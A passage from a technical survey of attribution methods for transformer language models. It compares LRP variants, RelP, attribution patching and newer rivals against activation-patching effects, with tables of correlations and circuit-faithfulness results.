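Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both orders, but these maps correlated at −0.37 with the removal effects, so they were not accurate even though they did not depend on the implementation. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping. The experiment therefore confirms the flaw in the rule but does not measure how much it matters in a language model.

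The paper then tested BERT, a 12-layer language model, on short film-review sentences (SST) and longer reviews (IMDB). The researchers removed a token by masking it so that the other tokens received no information from it. The table gives the average correlation with these removal effects and the area between the two deletion curves.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
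|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Removal effects themselves | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with the removal effects much better than AttnLRP does, but on IMDB the two methods are almost equal. Bypassing the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. The paper suggests two reasons: AttnLRP may give relevance to attention weights that only reflect the softmax's default of equal weights, and its Taylor expansion describes only small changes in match strength, while removing a token is a large change.

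In the last row, ranking tokens by their own removal effects on IMDB gave less than half the area that either version of LRP achieved, which is a reason not to treat the removal effects as the correct answer. A long review often repeats its verdict, and removing one word at a time misses this repeated evidence, while the deletion curves capture some of it. The study does not include gradient times input, so it cannot show whether the LRP rules predict removal effects better than that simpler method.

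### Which rules count as LRP

These results make it hard to say whether LRP beats gradients in transformers unless we specify the LRP rules. If conservation defines LRP, CP-LRP fits the definition better than AttnLRP, which lets the softmax absorb relevance. AttnLRP is the better fit if the aim is to send relevance back through every operation, because CP-LRP stops at the attention weights. Deep Taylor decomposition does not determine which to use, since it leaves open how to choose a reference point and what to do with the bias.

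The name LRP covers more than one method. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that early implementations of LRP for transformers used its rules only inside the attention blocks. They did not redistribute relevance through the activation functions of the small networks between these blocks. This omission matters because many transformers use smooth activation functions, for which LRP and the gradient differ.

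The choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP also depends on what the user wants to know. CP-LRP traces which tokens supplied the content that reached the output. AttnLRP also assigns relevance to tokens for directing attention to other tokens, as the word "capital" might do in a question about a country. Deleting a token removes both its content and its influence on attention, so neither rule is certain to match the effect of deleting it.

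### Attribution to position

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need information about each token's position. Older models add a position vector to each embedding. Many recent ones use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP methods for transformers left out the positional part of the input.

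When a transformer adds a position vector to a word vector, the epsilon rule divides relevance between them in proportion to their values, as it does for any sum. If one number in the first layer's input is 3, with 2 from the word and 1 from its position, a relevance of 6 is split into 4 for the word and 2 for the position. Reporting only the word's share breaks conservation. When Ali and colleagues checked conservation, they avoided this by treating the combined vector as the input.

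Rotary encoding acts in every layer, so Bakish and colleagues collect relevance for position separately in each. They give the rotation half the relevance that reaches the rotated queries and keys. This requires a method such as AttnLRP, because CP-LRP passes no relevance to the queries and keys.

The method was tested on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model fine-tuned on film reviews. Restoring the most relevant tokens first gave an area under the probability curve of 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. Position alone reached 0.771, so it carried nearly as much information about which tokens mattered. On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, the result rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-word prediction.

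On image transformers, the new method was better at identifying patches the model could do without, but in half the tests it was worse than AttnLRP at finding the patches whose removal lowered accuracy most.

The gain may also come partly from adding up only the positive contributions across layers. Without this step, the method's result on film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below that of AttnLRP. Because the step discards negative contributions, the final values no longer add up to the output score and cannot show when a token's position counted against the output.

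### Explaining failures on realistic benchmarks

The tests so far compare methods on tasks chosen for evaluation. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether AttnLRP can help explain the mistakes that language models make on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they find the first wrong token and a correct alternative, and attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, as it does in the difference between two class logits.

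The 926 failures studied came from Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, on tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. The tool-use inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens. A failure was usable only if an alternative token put the model back on a correct course and the logit difference was more than 1. Between 17% and 41% of failures on each benchmark met these conditions, or about a fifth overall. The method does not cover errors that build up over many steps rather than coming from a single wrong token.

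In one case, the instructions prohibited commas, but the smallest model wrote one. In its heatmap, the word "commas" had no negative relevance, meaning that the instruction did not count against the comma. The same word had clearly negative relevance in the 4-billion-parameter model. Underweighting relevant tokens, as the smallest model did here, was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

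For most of the usable failures in instruction following, programming and tool use, Tan and colleagues judged that the heatmap alone revealed the problem. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained even after they traced relevance through the layers. For example, after computing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, the model chose the digit 0 where 1 was correct. Relevance for the input tokens gives little information about how the network carried out the calculation.

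These judgements came from people inspecting heatmaps, so they partly measure plausibility. A perturbation experiment provides more direct evidence. Masking an average of about two of the highest-relevance tokens was enough to change the model's incorrect output.

The instructions and the rest of the prompt also had more negative relevance in larger models on these cases, which Tan and colleagues interpret as evidence that the models had improved for the right reasons. But larger models also had lower logit differences, and the tokens' relevances approximately add up to that difference, so the total is more negative partly because the output improved. How the change is distributed among the tokens is more informative.

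The heatmaps also leave out some of the relevance. Tokens that mark the beginning of a text or message often receive very large values because many tokens attend to them by default. Tan and colleagues exclude these tokens when scaling the heatmap. This makes the remaining tokens readable, but the colours don't show how much of the logit difference those tokens account for.

### Assigning rules automatically

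Computing a gradient for a new architecture takes no extra work, because standard software records each operation in a graph and has a rule for its derivative, but LRP has usually needed new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) reports that the library for AttnLRP supports a short list of model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT and GPT-2, and needs a modified copy of each model.

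DynamicLRP assigns rules to elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers. Its rules for 47 types of operation covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 architectures, including models for speech and for charts.

The main difficulty is that the graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the software does not keep a or b, but LRP needs both values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones this step and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then completes the step and passes the relevance on.

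Lee and Millan Arias report results that match or exceed those of specialised software. On the image classifier VGG, the area between the deletion curves was 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an existing LRP library, and the results were equivalent on an image transformer. They also report practical speed and memory use for models of up to about a billion parameters. At least for models in that range, this removes much of the practical advantage of gradients.

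Automation does not determine which rules are right. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. Bach and colleagues showed that this can make evidence against a class look like evidence for it. When rules are applied to individual operations, the relevance of each factor in a product can also depend on how the factors are grouped, since (x1·x2)·x3 and x1·(x2·x3) produce different graphs.

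## Does relevance track importance better for parts inside a language model?

A language model's internal parts include attention heads (separate attention operations that run in parallel in each layer), the MLPs that process each token after attention, and the individual neurons in those MLPs. Claims about which of these parts produced an output are easier to test than claims about which pixels or words did, because a researcher can overwrite any activation while the model runs.

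Activation patching does this with a pair of prompts. Suppose the original prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to", which the model should continue with "John". The patch prompt swaps the roles of the two names, so that the right answer is "Mary". The score f is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". One runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the activation a of one part with its activation a′ from the patch prompt, and lets the later layers recompute. The effect of the part is

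c = f(original prompt, with a replaced by a′) − f(original prompt).

This measure is causal because it is the change in the output caused by an intervention. It is also a removal effect whose baseline comes from another prompt, so each activation is one that the model produces on ordinary text. The choice of prompts still matters, because a part with the same activation for both prompts has an effect of zero, however much the model depends on it, just as replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. If two parts do the same job, patching either one alone may change little.

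### Estimating every patch at once

Patching requires a separate forward pass for every part. Llama 3.1 8B, a medium-sized open model, has 1,024 attention heads and far more neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using the gradient at the original prompt:

c ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a.

If the activation is a list of numbers, one multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products. The method takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes it as gradient times input, rediscovered under a new name. The baseline is the other prompt's activation instead of zero, so the estimate already includes the factor that the raw gradient lacks.

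Relevance patching keeps this formula and changes only the gradient. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace it with LRP's propagation coefficient ρ, the number by which LRP multiplies an activation to obtain its relevance, R = a·ρ:

c ≈ (a′ − a) · ρ.

In a ReLU network under LRP-0, ρ is the gradient, so the two estimates are the same. They differ in transformers because LRP treats some operations as constants. Both estimates multiply by the same activation difference, so any gap between them comes from the propagation rules. Many earlier comparisons between LRP and raw gradients could not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the multiplication.

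In their experiments, Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 in the linear layers, held the denominators of normalization constant, and applied a similar rule to activation functions. For two model families whose MLPs multiply activations together, they also split relevance equally between the factors. They did not hold the attention weights constant, so they used ordinary gradients for attention. In the two older families, GPT-2 and Pythia, relevance patching therefore differs from attribution patching only in how it handles normalization and activation functions.

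### Eight models and one task

Jafari and colleagues built 100 prompt pairs like the one above and tested eight models from four families. They computed the correlation between each estimate and the effects measured by activation patching. They did this for attention outputs, MLP outputs, and the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The table gives the correlations for five of the models.

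| Activation and estimate | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, gradient | 0.753 | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Residual stream, RelP | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.769 | 0.549 |
| Attention, gradient | 0.979 | 0.461 | 0.879 | 0.942 | 0.395 |
| Attention, RelP | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.903 | 0.956 | 0.569 |
| MLP, gradient | 0.195 | 0.006 | 0.501 | 0.910 | 0.471 |
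| MLP, RelP | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.622 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates were almost unrelated to the measured effects, while RelP nearly reproduced their pattern. Across all eight models, RelP had the higher correlation in every comparison but one of the 24, attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. In five of the other models, RelP improved the correlation for attention outputs by at most about 0.03, mainly because the gradient estimates already correlated well with the measured effects. Jafari and colleagues suggest that choosing the rules for attention more carefully could improve the results.

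The gradient's worst failures fit an explanation from Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching and co-wrote the RelP paper. Activations in the residual stream are large, so replacing them is a large change, and normalization makes its effect far from linear. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP works almost like a second embedding of the token, and linear estimates there are also unstable.

RelP was much less accurate for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study. Its correlation with the measured effects was 0.62, so a straight-line fit accounts for less than 40% of their variation. The results come from a single task with a fixed sentence pattern.

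### Why a less accurate slope can predict better

The gradient is exact for a tiny change, but patching makes a large one, so altering the gradient can improve the prediction. The normalized function from the discussion of transformers, f = x1/√(x1² + x2²), shows how. The table starts from the same point, (3, 4), and compares the actual change in f with two linear estimates, one from the ordinary gradient and one that holds the denominator constant at 5.

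| Change | Actual effect | Gradient | Constant denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 3 to 3.1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| x1 from 3 to −3 | −1.2 | −0.77 | −1.2 |

The gradient is right for the small step because it includes the growth of the denominator as x1 grows, which slows the rise in f. When x1 goes from 3 to −3, the denominator shrinks and then returns to 5, so extrapolating the gradient as if the denominator shrank steadily gives the wrong answer. Holding the denominator at 5 gives the exact effect because that is its value at both ends.

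This advantage depends on the denominators being similar for the original and the patched activations. That is plausible for two prompts that differ only in the roles of two names. It fails when a change acts through the denominator, as setting x2 to zero did earlier.

Smooth activation functions behave similarly. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies a neuron's total z by a factor Φ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = −1, the output is −0.16 and the slope is −0.08. Raising z to 1 raises the output by 1.0, but extrapolating from the slope gives a fall of 0.17. LRP holds the factor Φ(z) constant at 0.16, which gives a rise of 0.32, far too small but with the right sign. For a change from −1 to 0, holding the factor constant gives the exact change in output.

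The benefit therefore comes from removing curvature terms, the parts of a derivative that describe how a denominator or a factor is changing at one point. Those terms can make estimates over a long distance less accurate. The tests show that removing them often helps in practice, but not that relevance is a more accurate derivative.

Gradients can also mislead when a slope is too shallow, as happens with the softmax in attention. Suppose a token's match strengths for two others are 5 and 0, so that the first receives 99.3% of the attention. Lowering the 5 to 0 reduces the first token's weight by 0.49, but the gradient predicts a reduction of only 0.03 because the softmax is so flat at this point. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proposes GIM, which recomputes the softmax during the backward pass with a temperature of 2. This halves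 the match strengths, which spreads the attention more evenly and raises the predicted reduction in the example to 0.18. GIM also holds normalization denominators constant and divides the gradient at each product by the number of factors, so it overlaps considerably with LRP despite its different origin.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) diagnoses errors in attribution patching and proposes a second-order correction that estimates curvature instead of removing it.

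But a second-order term does not always help over such distances. When x1 goes from 3 to −3 in the example, adding the ordinary second-order Taylor term changes the estimate from −0.77 to −1.60. The new estimate overshoots the actual effect of −1.2 by almost as much as the old one undershot it.

### Finding circuits

Researchers often use these estimates to find a circuit, a small set of parts that can carry out a task largely without the rest of the model. Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject in Pythia-70M. The parts were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few active features, which people can often interpret. They used 300 examples to choose the features and 100 others to test them. If the rest of the model is replaced by average activations, the faithfulness of a circuit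 C is

[f(C) − f(∅)] / [f(M) − f(∅)],

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model.

RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, and somewhat more faithful in two settings, one of which used neurons instead of features. Integrated gradients used ten steps along its path, while RelP needed only two forward passes and one backward pass. The evidence that RelP takes less computation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

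Other researchers have since tested RelP on larger models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced integrated gradients with RelP in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a public set of circuit-finding tasks. On Llama 3.1, the distance between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's ranged from 0.00 to 0.15, where 0 is a perfect match. These figures are for the best of several RelP variants, so they may be slightly optimistic.

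Papers now use the name RelP for different calculations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also holds the attention weights constant, and it patches in the other direction, from the original prompt into the altered one. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a version without a second prompt. This version multiplies the modified gradient by the activation itself, which makes zero the reference. The paper treats the scores as hypotheses about which neurons matter, to be checked by other means.

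### Reading concepts from early layers

The same changes to the backward pass can help show what a model represents partway through its computation. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. It replaces the later layers with one linear map, which is the gradient of the final layer's activations with respect to the earlier activations, averaged over many texts and positions. The model's output weights then convert the result into a score for each token in its vocabulary.

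These lists are often incoherent in early layers, possibly because errors in the gradient build up over the many layers above. The R-lens, presented in a 2026 forum post, treats normalization denominators and the nonlinear factors of activation functions as constants when computing the gradient. It halves the gradient at products within the MLPs and leaves attention unchanged. In models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, it also treats the weights that select those subnetworks as constants.

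The developers tested whether a concept the model needed but the prompt did not state appeared among each lens's top ten tokens. For "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", that concept is "Mars". The R-lens found such concepts more often than the Jacobian lens, both in the first half of the layers and overall, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. It had no advantage in the smallest model with specialised subnetworks or the smallest without them. In one example about sushi's country of origin, "Japan" appeared in layer 2 with the R-lens and in layer 14 with the Jacobian lens.

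A readable list could still mislead, so the developers also removed the direction that each lens associated with the intermediate concept from the model's activations. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens direction in nearly all the models. The exceptions were two smaller models with specialised subnetworks, when the developers removed the direction from only the first half of the layers. This is causal evidence that the R-lens directions matter, but it comes from the developers' own informal report and a small set of questions.

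### Relevance of individual weights

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use LRP to choose which parts of a model to delete, including individual weights. They average each part's relevance over a set of reference texts and delete the parts with the lowest averages. An earlier method chose which parts to delete using activations recorded in the forward pass. They report that using LRP can make Llama and OPT models substantially smaller with minimal loss of performance.

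The texts used to compute relevance determine what the deletion achieves. Relevance on general text identifies parts that the model rarely needs, while relevance on examples of one task identifies the circuit for that task. To correct unwanted behaviour, such as toxic output, researchers compare relevance on toxic and general text and delete the parts that matter mainly for the toxic text.

In the small network, the LRP-0 message along each first-layer connection equals the weight multiplied by its gradient. It is therefore more informative to compare LRP with this product than with the gradient alone.

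Compression that ranks weights by signed average relevance can delete weights that affect the score before weights that don't. In the small network, the weight of −2 from x2 to h2 has the lowest relevance, at −0.5, so it would be deleted first. Deleting it raises the score from 3.5 to 4, while deleting the weight from x3, whose relevance is zero, leaves the score unchanged. A very important weight can also have an average relevance of zero if its relevance is positive for some texts and negative for others.

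### Newer rivals

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output weights for one token and passes them back through a linearized copy of the model. It then multiplies the value that reaches each part by that part's activation to get the part's attribution. The method is closely related to LRP because it holds normalization constant and uses AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax. Its main experiments include the raw gradient as a baseline, which most studies of transformers leave out, but they don't include RelP or AttnLRP.

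Jantsch and colleagues ranked all the attention heads and MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, then removed the highest-ranked parts in one test and kept only those parts in another. The table gives the difference between the two resulting areas, and higher is better. The two tasks were completing factual statements and identifying the indirect object.

| Ranking | Factual statements | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|
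| Random | 7.78 | 5.69 |
| Raw gradient | 27.34 | 30.95 |
| Attribution patching | 81.39 | 84.39 |
| Attention heads by size of activation | 92.77 | 92.92 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.50 | 86.87 |

Attribution patching scored far higher than the raw gradient, which confirms how much the activation factor missing from the raw gradient matters for internal parts. But ranking attention heads by the size of their activations, without any gradient, scored higher still, and on the indirect-object task it also beat the new method. Circuits also score higher on this measure if they make the right token more probable than the full model does, so a result can exceed 100.

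Over 200 indirect-object prompts, attributions for the 1,024 attention heads had a correlation of 0.80 with the effects measured by activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which Jantsch and colleagues attribute to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise.

Arora and colleagues compare their method, Matryoshka attribution, with both RelP and AttnLRP. Matryoshka attribution learns a ranking instead of calculating it from one backward pass. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked parts and replaces the activations of the others with those from a second prompt. It then uses the gradient, as ordinary training does, to adjust the ranking so that the model's original answer is preserved.

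On MIB, the learned ranking outperformed every baseline by a statistically significant margin. The baselines for whole attention heads and MLPs included RelP and AttnLRP. Learning the ranking at that level took 500 training steps with one backward pass each, about as much computation as running RelP on 500 examples. A version that ranks connections between parts led the public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

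AttnLRP's rankings were similar to the learned ones and to those from patching each part separately. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with these rankings about MLPs but not about attention heads, the same pattern that Jafari and colleagues found in most of their models. The size of the lead is harder to interpret, because the leaderboard measures how much of the original logit difference a circuit retains, and a circuit can exceed the full model's difference by leaving out parts that work against the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a measure that rewards small circuits that still give the right answer. On that measure, their default version was sometimes slightly behind integrated gradients.
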